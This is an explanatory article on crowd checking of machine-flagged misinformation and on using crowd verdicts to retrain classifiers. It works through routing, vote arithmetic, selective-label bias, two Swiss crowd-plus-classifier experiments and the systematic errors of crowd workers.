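# Crowd checking of automated misinformation flags and its use in retraining classifiers

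## How crowd checking and retraining fit together

Crowd checking is a way of moderating online content in which a machine-learning model flags posts or articles that may be false and several non-experts judge whether each flag is right. Whoever runs the system may then use their answers to train the next version of the model. Two researchers in Switzerland tried a form of crowd checking with paid workers in 2018, and X (formerly Twitter) now runs a related system in which AI drafts notes on misleading posts and users rate the drafts.

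The method exists because professional fact-checkers are too few and too slow to keep up with what people post. A fact-checker has to choose a claim, find evidence, judge the claim and explain the judgment. *The state of human-centered NLP technology for fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites practitioners who report that a check published after the first few hours does little to change the course of a false story. The number of fact-checking projects is also falling. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), a yearly count for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, lists 437 active projects worldwide, down from 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. PolitiFact (2026), an American fact-checking outlet, reports that the projects are spread across 116 countries, an average of fewer than four per country.

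Automation alone does not remove the shortage, because the models learn from labels that fact-checkers supply. In *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) make this point and add that such models adapt slowly to new topics and that adversaries can manipulate them. They screened 3,956 papers and kept 88 in which crowds take an active part. They sort the crowd's work into three roles: annotators identify misinformation, evaluators judge how well corrections work, and creators write corrections. They assign the checking of a machine's flags to annotators, under the heading "machine-assisted labelling", and list only four works there, so research on it was thin when they searched in 2022.

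### What the words mean

Researchers do not agree on what counts as misinformation. He and colleagues include fake news, rumours, false information and conspiracy theories, and many writers use the word whether or not the person posting means to deceive. In a working system, the training labels determine what counts. A label may be a fact-checking site's rating, such as "mostly false", or the shared opinion of several readers. According to *False memories to fake news* (2026), researchers often use a much cruder rule and count a post as misinformation when it links to a website known to be unreliable. That rule misses every false statement posted without a link, and it can flag a true article on an unreliable site.

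A classifier is a model that assigns an item to a class, here "false" or "true", usually by estimating a probability. A flag is the classifier's output when it marks an item as possible misinformation. A flag is weaker evidence than a fact-check because a classifier can score well by learning the wording or topics that happened to accompany falsehood in its training data. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) tested detectors on items that could be classified only with factual knowledge and found that they did barely better than chance, although the same kinds of detector did very well on standard benchmarks.

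The crowd is a group of many non-experts, paid or volunteer, who judge the same items. The crowd verdict is the single answer that a rule computes from several people's judgments of one item.

### One cycle

A full cycle has six steps.

1. The classifier computes, for every new post, a probability that the post is false.
2. A routing rule picks the posts that people will see. The simplest rule picks every post whose probability passes a threshold, in other words every flagged post.
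3. The system shows each of these posts to several people, who answer the same question without conferring.
4. An aggregation rule, such as majority vote, turns their answers into a crowd verdict.
5. The platform acts on the verdict. It may remove the post, attach a warning, show the post to fewer people, or drop the flag.
6. Engineers add the posts and their verdicts to the training data and retrain the classifier, which means adjusting its parameters to fit the enlarged set of labels. The changed classifier scores the next batch.

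The choice of which posts to send to people affects both error correction and retraining. An operator who wants to correct as many mistakes as possible will send the posts the classifier is least certain about, while one who mainly wants a better classifier will send those whose labels should improve it most, a practice called active learning. These are often the same posts. Das and colleagues describe work by Farinneya and colleagues (2021) in which a rumour detector trained on its least certain items matched ordinary training with far fewer labels. But certainty is an unreliable basis for routing. In experiments by Qu and colleagues (2021), covered in the same review, neither the model's confidence nor the confidence that crowd workers reported was a good indicator of a correct answer.

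The third step also involves choosing whether to tell people that the machine has flagged the post. Seeing the flag first may bias their answers towards it, an effect called anchoring. The fourth step can also do more than count votes, for instance by giving more weight to people with a good record.

X currently uses the same general process but divides the work differently. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), an experienced note writer flags a post, a language model drafts a note, and contributors rate the draft. The scoring program needs at least five ratings to run.

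### Three uses of a human answer

Descriptions of these systems often run together three things that a human answer can do.

Crowd checking can correct the label of an individual item. For example, if the classifier labels an article false and the crowd labels it true, the system records "true". This correction does not change the classifier, which will make the same mistake on the next similar article.

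Human answers can also serve as inputs to the classifier. People answer small questions about an article, such as whether it names an author, and the classifier uses their answers along with the article's wording. This may improve its decisions a good deal, but it requires human answers for every new article classified this way.

Finally, the answer can become a training label and change the model's parameters. This is the only use that extends the crowd's work to posts no person has looked at. A retrained classifier would also keep any gains if the checkers stopped work, whereas corrections and human inputs would cease.

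The literature does not always distinguish crowd checking from retraining. He et al. write that the 2018 system used the crowd's feedback to refine its classifiers. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) describes the same system as an algorithm that determines whether to ask a crowd. The second description fits the account by Shabani, one of the system's designers. In Shabani's thesis, *Hybrid Human-Machine Information Systems for Data Classification* (2023), the crowd's answers become the final labels of articles on which the classifiers were unsure. The thesis mentions that the results may contribute to retraining, but reports no retraining for this experiment.

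A published gain in the combined score of people and machine is evidence about the effect of correction. To measure the effect of retraining, an experimenter has to run the old and new classifiers on the same fresh posts without human help.

### Measuring the result

Four measures recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of all items that the system classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are false. Recall is the share of all false items that the system flags. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

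F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are false, and a classifier flags 160 posts, of which 80 are false. Its precision is 80/160, or 50%, its recall is 80/100, or 80%, and its F1 score is 0.62. It correctly flagged 80 false posts and correctly left 820 true ones alone, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy, because 900 of the posts are true, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a classifier when false posts are rare.

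Now five people check each flag. Each is right 70% of the time, on false and true posts alike, and they err independently of one another. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so the probability is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

On average, the majority upholds 67 of the 80 correct flags and 13 of the 80 mistaken ones, and drops the rest.

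| | Classifier alone | After the crowd check |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 80 | about 67 |
| True posts flagged | 80 | about 13 |
| False posts without a flag | 20 | about 33 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 95.4% |
| Precision | 50% | 83.7% |
| Recall | 80% | 67.0% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Recall falls because checking flags can remove them but never add new ones. Whether the gain in precision justifies the loss of recall depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. A platform that deletes them has more reason to accept lower recall than one that only attaches a mild warning.

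Precision after the check equals the majority's accuracy here only because half of the flags were correct. If the classifier had flagged 400 posts to catch the same 80 false ones, the same five-person majority would have raised precision from 20% to 56%. If the crowd had judged all 1,000 posts without a classifier, it would have caught 84 false posts but wrongly marked about 147 true ones as false, for a precision of 36%, and it would have required 5,000 judgments instead of 800. So a good part of the precision shown in the table after the crowd check comes from the classifier's selection.

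The margin of a vote indicates how likely the verdict is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each voter's chance of being right, q is the chance of being wrong, and d is the margin in votes. With p at 0.7, a five-to-nil vote is right 98.6% of the time and a four-to-one vote 92.7%. A three-to-two vote is right 70% of the time, no better than one person's opinion, and 44% of posts would end in such a vote. An operator could send those posts to more people or give them less weight in retraining.

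### When people make the same mistakes

The arithmetic above is a case of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves it for an odd number of independent voters who are each right with the same probability, greater than one half. The majority's chance of being right then rises with every pair of voters added, and approaches certainty. With nine checkers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 90% of the time. If the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Five people who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 32% of the time.

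The assumption most likely to fail is that people's errors are independent. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can erode the majority's advantage or even reverse it, and a small change to the example reproduces both effects. Suppose each person is right 85% of the time on three quarters of the flagged posts, which are easy, and 25% of the time on the rest, which are plausible but misleading. The average is still 70%, but the five-person majority is now right on 75.6% of posts, compared with 83.7% when errors were independent. A larger crowd brings the figure closer to 75%, because its majority is more likely to be wrong about the plausible posts. If people were instead right 95% of the time on half the posts and 45% of the time on the other half, five people would do about as well as one, and a very large crowd's accuracy would fall to 50%.

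A majority vote can improve accuracy even when the voters' errors are partly dependent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers built on the same underlying model, so their errors were not independent. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were made by neither of the others, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate, higher than any of the three alone. People have further reasons than classifiers to make the same errors, since they may share a political outlook or have seen the same false story elsewhere. He and colleagues raise shared political outlook as an open problem for labelling in groups, where contributors also see each other's work before the label is final.

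### Posts that nobody checks

The check does not catch the 20 false posts that the classifier never flagged. These posts are also missing from the new training labels, which can harm the next classifier.

Statisticians call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get a true label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that the related problem of verification bias has been familiar in medicine since a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. This bias makes a diagnostic test look better or worse than it is when doctors confirm the disease only in selected patients. A moderation system has the same problem with recall. An operator can estimate precision from checked flags alone, but calculating the 80% recall in the example requires knowing about the 20 posts that no one examined.

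There are two obvious ways to treat the 840 unflagged posts in retraining. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes the problems with both in a medical setting. One is to train only on checked cases. This discards most of the data, and the resulting model may not work well on the cases left out. In the example, half of the 160 checked posts are false, compared with a tenth of all posts, and the checked posts include none of the kind the classifier overlooks.

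The other way is to count every unchecked case as negative. The recorded label is then y × t, where y is 1 if the case is truly positive and t is 1 if someone tested it. An untested case is therefore recorded as 0 even if it is positive. Chang and Wiens give the example of cardiovascular disease, for which doctors test women too rarely. A model trained on such records may recommend testing women even less often. Among the 1,000 posts, this rule labels all 20 missed false posts as true, so retraining reinforces those errors. If those posts share a language or a topic, the classifier's tendency to miss false posts of that kind becomes more entrenched.

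Chang and Wiens propose a method that estimates labels for untested cases and accounts for each case's chance of having been tested. They point out that it cannot learn about cases that had no chance of being tested. A strict flagging threshold creates such cases, because posts below it never reach a checker.

The direct remedy is to send people a random sample of unflagged posts as well, but so few of these are false that finding each one takes many checks. A sample of 100 would contain two or three false posts on average. The same five-person majority vote would catch about two of them and mislabel about 16 true posts as false, so most of the "false" labels would be wrong. Auditing unflagged posts therefore takes more checkers per post, or more accurate ones, than checking flags does.

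## Two Swiss experiments that added crowd workers to a fake-news classifier

A system that shows people only flagged posts can correct false alarms but never missed fakes. If people instead see the articles the classifier is unsure about, whichever label it gave, their answers can correct both kinds of mistake. Shabani and Sokhn (2018), in *Hybrid Machine-Crowd Approach for Fake News Detection*, tried this with paid workers and American political news. The figures here come from Shabani's Basel thesis, which gives the full account. In 2021 Shabani, Sokhn and two colleagues tried another design, in which a classifier used workers' answers to short questions about each article.

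### Fake news or satire

The 2018 experiment used Golbeck and colleagues' dataset of 283 fake news articles and 203 satirical ones, published between January 2016 and October 2017. No website contributed more than five articles, which limits how much a classifier can gain by learning one site's style. One fake article reported that Texas had legalised marijuana. In one satirical article, President Obama loses a basketball game to Kobe Bryant and vents his anger on the White House staff.

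Neither story is true, and the dataset contains no accurate reporting. Workers and classifiers had to distinguish articles written to deceive from articles written to amuse. A good score on that task is weak evidence that a system can tell false news from true news.

The two researchers who reviewed every article for the original dataset also disagreed about some of them. Shabani reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.686 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect) and an "accuracy" of 84.3%. The accuracy figure is probably the share of articles on which the two agreed, because that rate of agreement, with classes of this size, gives a kappa of about 0.68. If so, the reviewers disagreed about nearly one article in six, and every score in the experiment depends on how those disagreements were settled.

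Shabani and Sokhn first measured what classifiers could do alone. They trained five standard kinds on several sets of features:

- counts of words and short phrases, weighted so that rare ones matter more
- 93 categories from a psychological word-counting program
- scores for sentiment and for how certain the writing sounds
- two measures of how closely the top ten Google results for a headline resembled it, on the assumption that publishers of fake news soon take their articles down

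They tested the classifiers with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the articles into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has served as the test. A program that always answered "fake" would score 58%. Logistic regression on the word counts alone scored 78.95%, about the same as the 79.1% reported by the dataset's creators. With all the features, a neural network did best, at 81.64%, followed by a support vector machine (80.82%) and logistic regression (80.18%). The two classifiers built from decision trees scored about 72%.

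The researchers then posted all 486 articles on Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform. Each worker saw the headline, the text and, for all but 22 articles, a link to the source. Workers could search the web before choosing "fake" or "satire". They did not see the classifiers' answers, so they could not anchor on them.

To control quality, the researchers disqualified anyone who got fewer than 70% of the test questions with known answers right. Workers also had to be ranked as experienced by the platform, come from a list of 15 countries, and work in English. Five people judged each article, for two cents a task, and their votes decided its label. These filters left 79 of 1,088 workers, who each judged about 31 articles on average. The job took 29 hours and cost $78, or 16 cents an article.

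The crowd verdict matched the dataset's label on 84% of articles. If five people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority will be right 83.7% of the time. If each is right 75% of the time, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. Since the test questions excluded people who scored below 70%, most of the remaining workers should have been better than that, and their majority should have beaten 84%. Perhaps they were less accurate on ordinary articles than on the test questions, or tended to misread the same articles. Some of the dataset's labels may also be wrong. The overall accuracy is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

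### How the routing rule worked

The researchers kept the three best classifiers for the combined system. Each gives a probability along with its answer. The researchers chose values for the routing rule's three settings: the probability an answer must reach to count (0.72), the number of classifiers that must reach it (two), and the number of those that must give the same answer (two).

Suppose logistic regression classifies an article as "fake" with probability 0.81, the support vector machine as "fake" with 0.75, and the neural network as "satire" with 0.60. Two labels pass the threshold and agree, so the system records "fake" without sending the article to the crowd. If the support vector machine's probability were 0.70, only one label would pass and the article would go to the crowd. It would also go to the crowd if the support vector machine had classified it as "satire" with 0.75,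 because the two passing labels would conflict.

| | Accuracy | Articles sent to the crowd | Cost of crowd work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 81.64% | none | none |
| Crowd alone | 84% | 486 | $78 |
| Combination | 87.2% | about 204 (42%) | about $34 |

The last row appears to be calculated from existing answers rather than from a second run with workers. The crowd had already judged all 486 articles, and Shabani labels the combination's cost and waiting time as estimates. The estimated waiting time is still 29 hours, although 204 articles would take about 12 hours at the rate given for smaller portions of the data.

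The table does not give the classifiers' accuracy on the articles they settled alone, but the other figures imply it. If the crowd was right on 84% of the routed articles, as it was on articles in general, then

0.42 × 0.84 + 0.58 × x = 0.872,

so x is 0.895. The classifiers would have been right on about 89.5% of the articles they kept. The crowd may well have found the routed articles harder than average. If it got only 75% of them right, the classifiers must have been right on 96% of theirs.

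On the first assumption, the combination labelled about 424 articles correctly, compared with 397 for the best single classifier and 408 for the crowd. If the best classifier was also 89.5% right on the kept articles, it was only about 71% right on the 204 routed to the crowd, and the crowd's 84% accuracy on those articles produced the 27 extra correct labels. Each extra correct label cost an estimated $1.25.

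The combination beat the crowd alone because the classifiers were more accurate on the 282 articles that were not routed to people. The classifiers got about 252 of these right, while the crowd got about 237. On the routed articles, the combination and the crowd give identical answers, so those articles don't contribute to the difference. Asking the crowd about the other 282 as well would have cost money and lowered the score. Sending more articles to people therefore helps only where the crowd is more likely to be right than the classifiers.

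### How far to trust the 87.2%

A lead of 16 articles is small. If the classifiers and the crowd erred independently on the 282 kept articles, only the classifiers would be right on about 40 of them and only the crowd on about 25. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twelve even if neither were really better. If their errors overlapped more, there would be fewer articles that only one of them got right, and the same lead would be stronger evidence of a real difference. The comparison with the best classifier is safer, because a 27-article lead is less likely to arise by chance.

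The researchers also chose and checked the settings on articles that count towards the final score of 87.2%. They tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 on the tenth of the articles where the classifiers had done worst, and 0.72 gave 85%. They then checked that threshold on the tenth where the classifiers had done best, and got 96%. If the ten parts are equal in size, the average over the other eight is about 86.4%, which cuts the lead over the crowd's overall score to 2.4 percentage points. That figure is still slightly favourable, because the researchers picked the three best classifiers by their results on the whole dataset.

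Duplication is a smaller worry. Shabani found nine articles that shared a headline with an article from another source, and most also had the same text. If one copy was in the training data and the other in the test data, the test was easier for the classifier than one with only new articles.

None of these numbers measures retraining, so evidence on what it adds has to come from other studies. The workers classified the articles without seeing the classifiers' labels, and the classifiers were trained only on the labels that came with the dataset. He and colleagues describe the system differently, as one in which workers verified the classifiers' labels and the classifiers were refined. Shabani's remark that results may be used for retraining comes from a general description of the thesis's three designs. The experiment itself measured accuracy, cost, waiting time and the share of articles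 routed.

### Whether confidence predicts correctness

A rule of this kind saves money only if the classifiers are right more often when they are confident. Shabani gives a reason to expect this. Classifiers are more likely to misclassify articles unlike those in their training data, and the probability they assign helps to identify such articles. However, an unfamiliar article may contain many words that were typical of satire in the training data, and the classifier will then give a high probability to the wrong answer.

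The rule works as long as answers above the threshold are right clearly more often than answers below it, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. For example, answers with a probability of 0.72 may be right 60% or 90% of the time.

A rough check of the Swiss figures suggests that the rule did separate easier articles from harder ones. If the classifiers' confidence had been unrelated to their accuracy, they would have been right on about 82% of the articles they kept, the same as on all articles. For overall accuracy to reach 87.2%, the crowd would then have had to be right on 95% of the routed articles and only 76% of the rest. That is possible, but it would mean that people did best on the articles that left the classifiers unsure. It is unclear how much of the separation was due to the confidence threshold, because the rule also required two classifiers to agree, and Shabani does not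 report the effect of each condition separately.

The 2021 experiments by Qu and colleagues were less encouraging, because confidence was a poor guide for both models and workers. Their follow-up, *Combining Human and Machine Confidence in Truthfulness Assessment* (2022), considers three sources of judgment: a model, crowd workers and experts. The model is cheap and fast but less accurate, while experts are accurate but slow and scarce. The obvious arrangement sends a claim from the model to the crowd when the model is unsure, and from the crowd to an expert when the workers are unsure. This requires useful confidence signals from both the model, whose confidence comes from an algorithm, and the workers, who report their own. If either signal is poor, the expensive judgments go to the wrong claims.

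The two sets of results need not conflict, since how well confidence predicts accuracy can differ between models and between kinds of material, but an operator cannot assume that confident classifications are reliable. An operator can test this by having people check a sample of the articles that the classifiers settled with confidence, and comparing the error rate there with the rate among uncertain ones. Without such a sample, the confident mistakes stay hidden. In the 2018 experiment, if the crowd was right on 84% of its share, the classifiers and crowd together made about 62 mistakes, nearly half of them on articles that the rule would never have shown to a person.

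Another option is to collect both model and crowd judgments for every item and combine them. *Combining Large Language Models and Crowdsourcing for Hybrid Human-AI Misinformation Detection* (Zeng, La Barbera and colleagues, 2024) compared simple averages, votes and new strategies called Model First, Worker First and Meta Vote on 120 statements from PolitiFact. Combining the judgments improved the assessments, but how well each strategy worked depended on the number of levels in the truthfulness scale. With only 120 statements, small differences between the strategies are hard to interpret.

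### Four questions about each article

Shabani, Charlesworth and colleagues (2021), in *SAMS*, did not ask workers for a verdict at all. The name stands for source, author, message and spelling, four things that guides to fact-checking commonly advise readers to look at. Workers answered yes or no to four questions:

1. Is there a source in the article?
2. Is there an author?
3. Is the message clear, unbiased and balanced?
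4. Is the spelling correct?

The articles were about COVID-19 and came from CoAID, a public dataset by Cui and Lee with 1,127 true news articles and 266 false ones. The researchers used all the false articles and a random 264 of the true ones, 530 in total. Three workers, one each from the United States, Europe and Asia, answered the questions for every article on the platform Microworkers. The researchers combined their answers with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how reliable each worker is. A trained annotator also answered the questions for all 530 articles, which took about 30 hours.

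The four answers became four extra inputs to the classifier, each a 0 or a 1. The other inputs were weighted word counts and a group of sentiment features that also included text length, all derived from the text alone. Shabani reports F1 scores as percentages for four kinds of classifier.

| Inputs | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
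| Word counts | 76.4 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| With sentiment features added | 82.2 | 80.6 | 87.6 | 91.5 |
| With the trained annotator's answers as well | 87.8 | 82.8 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| With the crowd's answers instead | 87.1 | 83.7 | 94.7 | 93.6 |

The abstract of the 2021 paper says the four questions improved results by "up to 7.1%". This is a 7.1-point rise in F1 for gradient boosting, from 87.6 to 94.7. The first 3.9 points only bring it level with the random forest, which scored 91.5 without human help and gained 2.1 points with it. An operator who used the best classifier in each case would gain 3.2 points, from 91.5 to 94.7. If accuracy rose by the same amount, about 17 more of the 530 articles would be classified correctly.

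Three of the four classifiers did slightly better with the crowd's answers than with the trained annotator's. The largest of these differences is 1.6 points, too small on 530 articles to show that three workers are better than one trained person. The results suggest that the questions are simple enough for untrained people to answer, which matters more to anyone who wants to use the questions at scale.

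The automatic sentiment features improved the random forest by 13.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the crowd. Such a large gain from a general-purpose sentiment tool and a word count may mean that the true and false articles in this dataset differ in ways that have little to do with truth. Shabani acknowledges a possible bias from the narrow range of sources and the length of the texts, which averaged only about 34 words. The workers, however, had instructions to open the link and inspect the original page. Some of the crowd's benefit may therefore come from the fuller article, and a classifier with access to the same page might have gained part of that benefit without the workers.

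In an analysis of which inputs mattered most, all four questions ranked above the automatic features, with message first, followed by spelling, source and author. The presence of a source had the strongest simple correlation with an article being true, at 0.57, compared with 0.51 for the message. The message question is the closest to a direct vote on whether an article is true, since someone who thinks an article is false is unlikely to call it clear, unbiased and balanced. Its usefulness may come partly from workers' overall opinion of the article, in which case their political leanings could affect their answers as they would a direct vote.

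The balanced sample also gives higher scores than the full collection would, because only 19% of articles in the full collection are false. A classifier that catches 94.7% of false articles and wrongly marks 5.3% of true ones as false has an F1 of 94.7% on equal numbers of each. With 19% false, the same error rates give a precision of about 81% and an F1 of about 87%. Precision would fall further on a social network, where false articles are probably an even smaller share.

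The main practical difference from the 2018 system is that SAMS needs people to work on every article, while the 2018 routing rule left 58% of articles to the classifiers. The SAMS classifier has learned to use the four answers, which people must supply for each new article. The experiment required 1,590 completed tasks, three for each article, and every further article would require three more. Shabani recommends this design where accuracy matters most, speed comes second and cost matters little. However, the classifier cannot use the crowd's answers until the slowest of three people has finished, and Shabani does not report how long the crowd job took or what it cost.

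The SAMS classifiers learned how to weigh the workers' four answers but not how to produce them, so without the workers an operator would have to return to a classifier trained on the text alone, whose best score was 91.5. Shabani proposes automating two of the questions. A program could check spelling and could often read the author's name from a news site's metadata, though finding the name is harder for stories that spread through social networks. An operator could also combine the two Swiss designs by asking people the questions only when a text-only classifier is unsure, but neither experiment tested this.

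## How crowd workers err when they judge news and political claims

The crowd in the 2018 Swiss experiment mislabeled 16% of articles. That figure does not separate random error, which tends to cancel out when judgments are averaged, from systematic error, which pushes many people in the same direction and remains after averaging.

The fullest evidence on how crowd workers misjudge news and political claims comes from a series of experiments that Roitero, Soprano, La Barbera, Draws, Demartini, Mizzaro and colleagues began publishing in 2020. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a University of Udine thesis, collects most of them.

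### The design of the experiments

The first large experiment used 180 statements by politicians that professional fact-checkers had already rated. PolitiFact supplied 120 American statements, twenty for each of its six ratings, which run from "Pants on Fire" to "True". RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian service, supplied 60, twenty for each of three ratings. About 600 Americans took part on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They saw each statement with its speaker and year, searched for evidence with a built-in search engine, and gave a rating and the address of a supporting web page. Ten people rated every statement on each of three scales, with 3, 6 and 101 levels, producing 5,400 judgments.

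The researchers added one obviously true statement and one obviously false one, and rejected workers who did not rate the false one lower. Depending on the scale, only 25% to 35% of those who started the job finished it, and about half gave up. The results therefore describe people willing to finish a long task for $1.50, who may differ from the users of a social network.

The search engine hid the websites that held the experts' ratings, but not every other fact-checking site. In a later experiment on COVID-19, 12% of the pages that workers cited came from Snopes and 7% from FactCheck.org. So some workers were reading a professional's verdict on the claim, which would not yet exist for a post that appeared an hour ago.

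### Agreement with the fact-checkers

Individual workers agreed very little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was between 0.07 and 0.13. The workers' average ratings loosely tracked the experts' ratings. Workers could not tell "Pants on Fire" from "False", and their averages for neighbouring PolitiFact ratings did not differ reliably. When the researchers merged the six ratings into two, the averages for the false and true halves clearly differed. The number of levels on the workers' scale made little difference.

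Soprano concludes that crowds can tell true statements from false ones with reasonably high accuracy. However, a crowd can give true and false statements different average ratings and still misclassify many individual statements. La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, report that the crowd classified between 57% and 63% of statements correctly in three earlier studies in the series, compared with 50% for guessing. They are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which study. Other researchers had reported more than 80%, among them Allen and colleagues (2021), whose politically balanced crowd judged news stories that Facebook had flagged.

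La Barbera and colleagues tested whether poor design explained the low scores by running an improved version of two of the weak studies, by Soprano and colleagues (2021) and Draws and colleagues (2022). They recruited 200 workers on Prolific, a platform with a better reputation for data quality, and paid about $10.80 an hour instead of about $7.25. They cut the number of statements per worker from eleven to eight, dropped a set of reasoning tests, and split a crowded screen into five steps. They also replaced the old statements, which dated from 2007 to 2015, with 120 PolitiFact statements from 2022.

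| | Soprano and colleagues (2021) | Draws and colleagues (2022) | La Barbera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements correctly labelled true or false | 57.1% | 58.0% | 81.7% |
| Agreement of the crowd's average with experts (alpha) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Pairs of statements that a worker ranked correctly | 62.0% | 61.9% | 81.2% |
| Agreement among workers (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

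The improvement is large, but the researchers changed the platform, pay, task and statements together, so the comparison cannot show which change produced it. Their impression is that worker quality mattered most. The completion rates fit that view. Of those who started the new task, 73% finished it, compared with 11% in the study by Draws and colleagues, although that study's task was longer.

The new workers' confidence was also more informative. In the two older studies, workers agreed least with the experts on the statements they felt surest about. In the new study, there was a weak positive relationship between confidence and agreement with the experts. La Barbera and colleagues suggest that the results of Qu and colleagues (2022), in which confidence was a poor guide to correctness, should be re-examined.

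Even the better workers often disagreed with one another, yet their average was right four times in five, as would be expected if much of their individual error was random. Agreement with the experts rose as the researchers averaged more workers and levelled off at eight to ten. Much of the remaining error is probably systematic, so adding workers would not remove it. Some of it may also be disagreement with debatable expert ratings.

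The COVID-19 experiment shows the two kinds of error more directly because the researchers repeated it. In May, June, July and August 2020, a new group of 100 workers rated the same 60 statements from early that year. Individual ratings from May and June correlated at only 0.33, while averages of ten ratings correlated at 0.87, so averaging removed most of the noise. But the averages also correlated at 0.87 among the ten statements that PolitiFact rated "False", so two separate crowds tended to believe the same false statements. For "Half True" statements, the correlation was about zero.

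### Overrating the truth

The best-documented systematic error is that workers rate statements as more true than experts do. Draws and colleagues converted all ratings to three levels, −1 for false, 0 for in between and 1 for true, and subtracted the expert's rating from the worker's. In the 2021 data the average difference was +0.32. Before collecting new data, they preregistered the prediction that workers would overrate truth, and they then found an average difference of +0.33 among 302 new workers. Workers would produce that figure if they rated one statement in three a level too high and got the rest right.

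Careless guessing would not explain why workers rated statements as too truthful on average. The sample held equal numbers of false, intermediate and true statements, so random answers would have overrated the false ones about as much as they underrated the true ones. In a sample made up mostly of false posts, such as the posts a good classifier flags, guessing would also raise the average rating.

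Soprano's inspection of 24 COVID-19 statements that workers often misjudged suggests several causes. Workers rated four "Pants on Fire" statements as true, apparently because they judged whether the politician had said the words, not whether the words were true. They rated thirteen statements by how plausible they sounded, in most cases after finding a fact-check with the correct verdict and departing from it. For example, some saw an exaggeration that made a serious point in the false claim that church services would not resume until everyone was vaccinated. Five other statements were alarming claims about how the virus spread. Most workers found articles that called these claims false but chose a middle rating, and some argued that it was safer to assume the worst.

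In the preregistered study, workers also overrated statements more when they liked the politician more (a correlation of 0.25), and dislike had the opposite effect. Every worker saw the speaker's name. Hiding the name might reduce this bias, but checkers need to know who is speaking to judge some claims.

For a platform, the direction of checkers' errors matters as much as their frequency. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 80 false posts and 80 true ones, and a five-person majority of checkers who were each right 70% of the time upheld about 67 correct flags and 13 mistaken ones. If the checkers instead lean towards "true", so that they are right 60% of the time on false posts and 80% on true ones, their average accuracy is still 70%, but the majority upholds about 55 correct flags and 5 mistaken ones. Precision rises from 84% to 92%, and recall falls from 67% to 55%. Users are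 wrongly accused less often but see more false posts, and any labels kept for retraining also lean towards "true".

Several changes to the task reduced overrating:

- Averaging the ratings worked better than a majority vote, which left more false statements with a high rating.
- The redesign by La Barbera and colleagues lowered the ratings of false statements more than it changed those of true ones.
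- In an experiment with claims based on Wikipedia, a machine-written explanation cut the number of judgments that accepted a false claim from 122 to 93.

If crowd workers consistently rate posts as more accurate than they are, an operator who has some posts with known labels could also correct for this by requiring a higher average accuracy rating before removing a flag. This would not correct errors on posts that mislead people for reasons specific to each post.

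### Workers' politics

The evidence on workers' politics is less consistent. In the first experiment, Soprano and colleagues scored workers on how well they separated true statements from false ones, in standardised units where higher is better. Liberals averaged 0.25 and conservatives −0.21, but the party that workers named made no reliable difference. Their opinion on a wall along the Mexican border did make a reliable difference, with supporters scoring −0.38 and opponents 0.17. In the COVID-19 experiment, very conservative workers chose the exact PolitiFact rating 13% of the time, compared with 21% for both conservative and very liberal workers. Only about one worker in eleven was very conservative, so the 13% figure is based on few people.

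Draws and colleagues found a similar pattern when they explored the 2021 data. Republicans overrated statements more than others did, especially statements from their own side. The preregistered study then found no reliable effect of workers' party, or of its match with the speaker's party, on the direction of their errors. This result deserves more weight because the researchers chose the sample size to detect small effects, whereas the exploratory analysis examined so many worker traits that some differences would have appeared by chance.

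Two groups can lean the same way and still make different numbers of mistakes, so the preregistered result does not mean that every group is equally accurate. La Barbera and colleagues report accuracies of 75.8% for Democrats, 76.1% for independents and 65.4% for Republicans. Accuracy here means agreement with professional fact-checkers, so a group that disputes their judgments counts as less accurate.

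All three subgroups scored below the whole crowd's 81.7%, which the researchers take as confirmation that political diversity helps. Diversity may help, but the gap may also reflect crowd size, because each subgroup supplies fewer ratings per statement and smaller crowds are usually less accurate whatever their politics. A fairer test would compare mixed and one-party crowds of the same size.

Diversity helps more clearly when people favour their own side. In the preregistered study, 53% of workers were Democrats and 27% were Republicans, so any partisan errors would not cancel out. Recruiting equal numbers from each side is the obvious precaution. Partisanship may also be stronger where volunteers choose what to judge, as Allen and colleagues found among early users of what became Community Notes. In the COVID-19 experiment, weighting workers' judgements by their politics or their score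 on reasoning questions did not noticeably improve agreement with experts.

### Topic and delay

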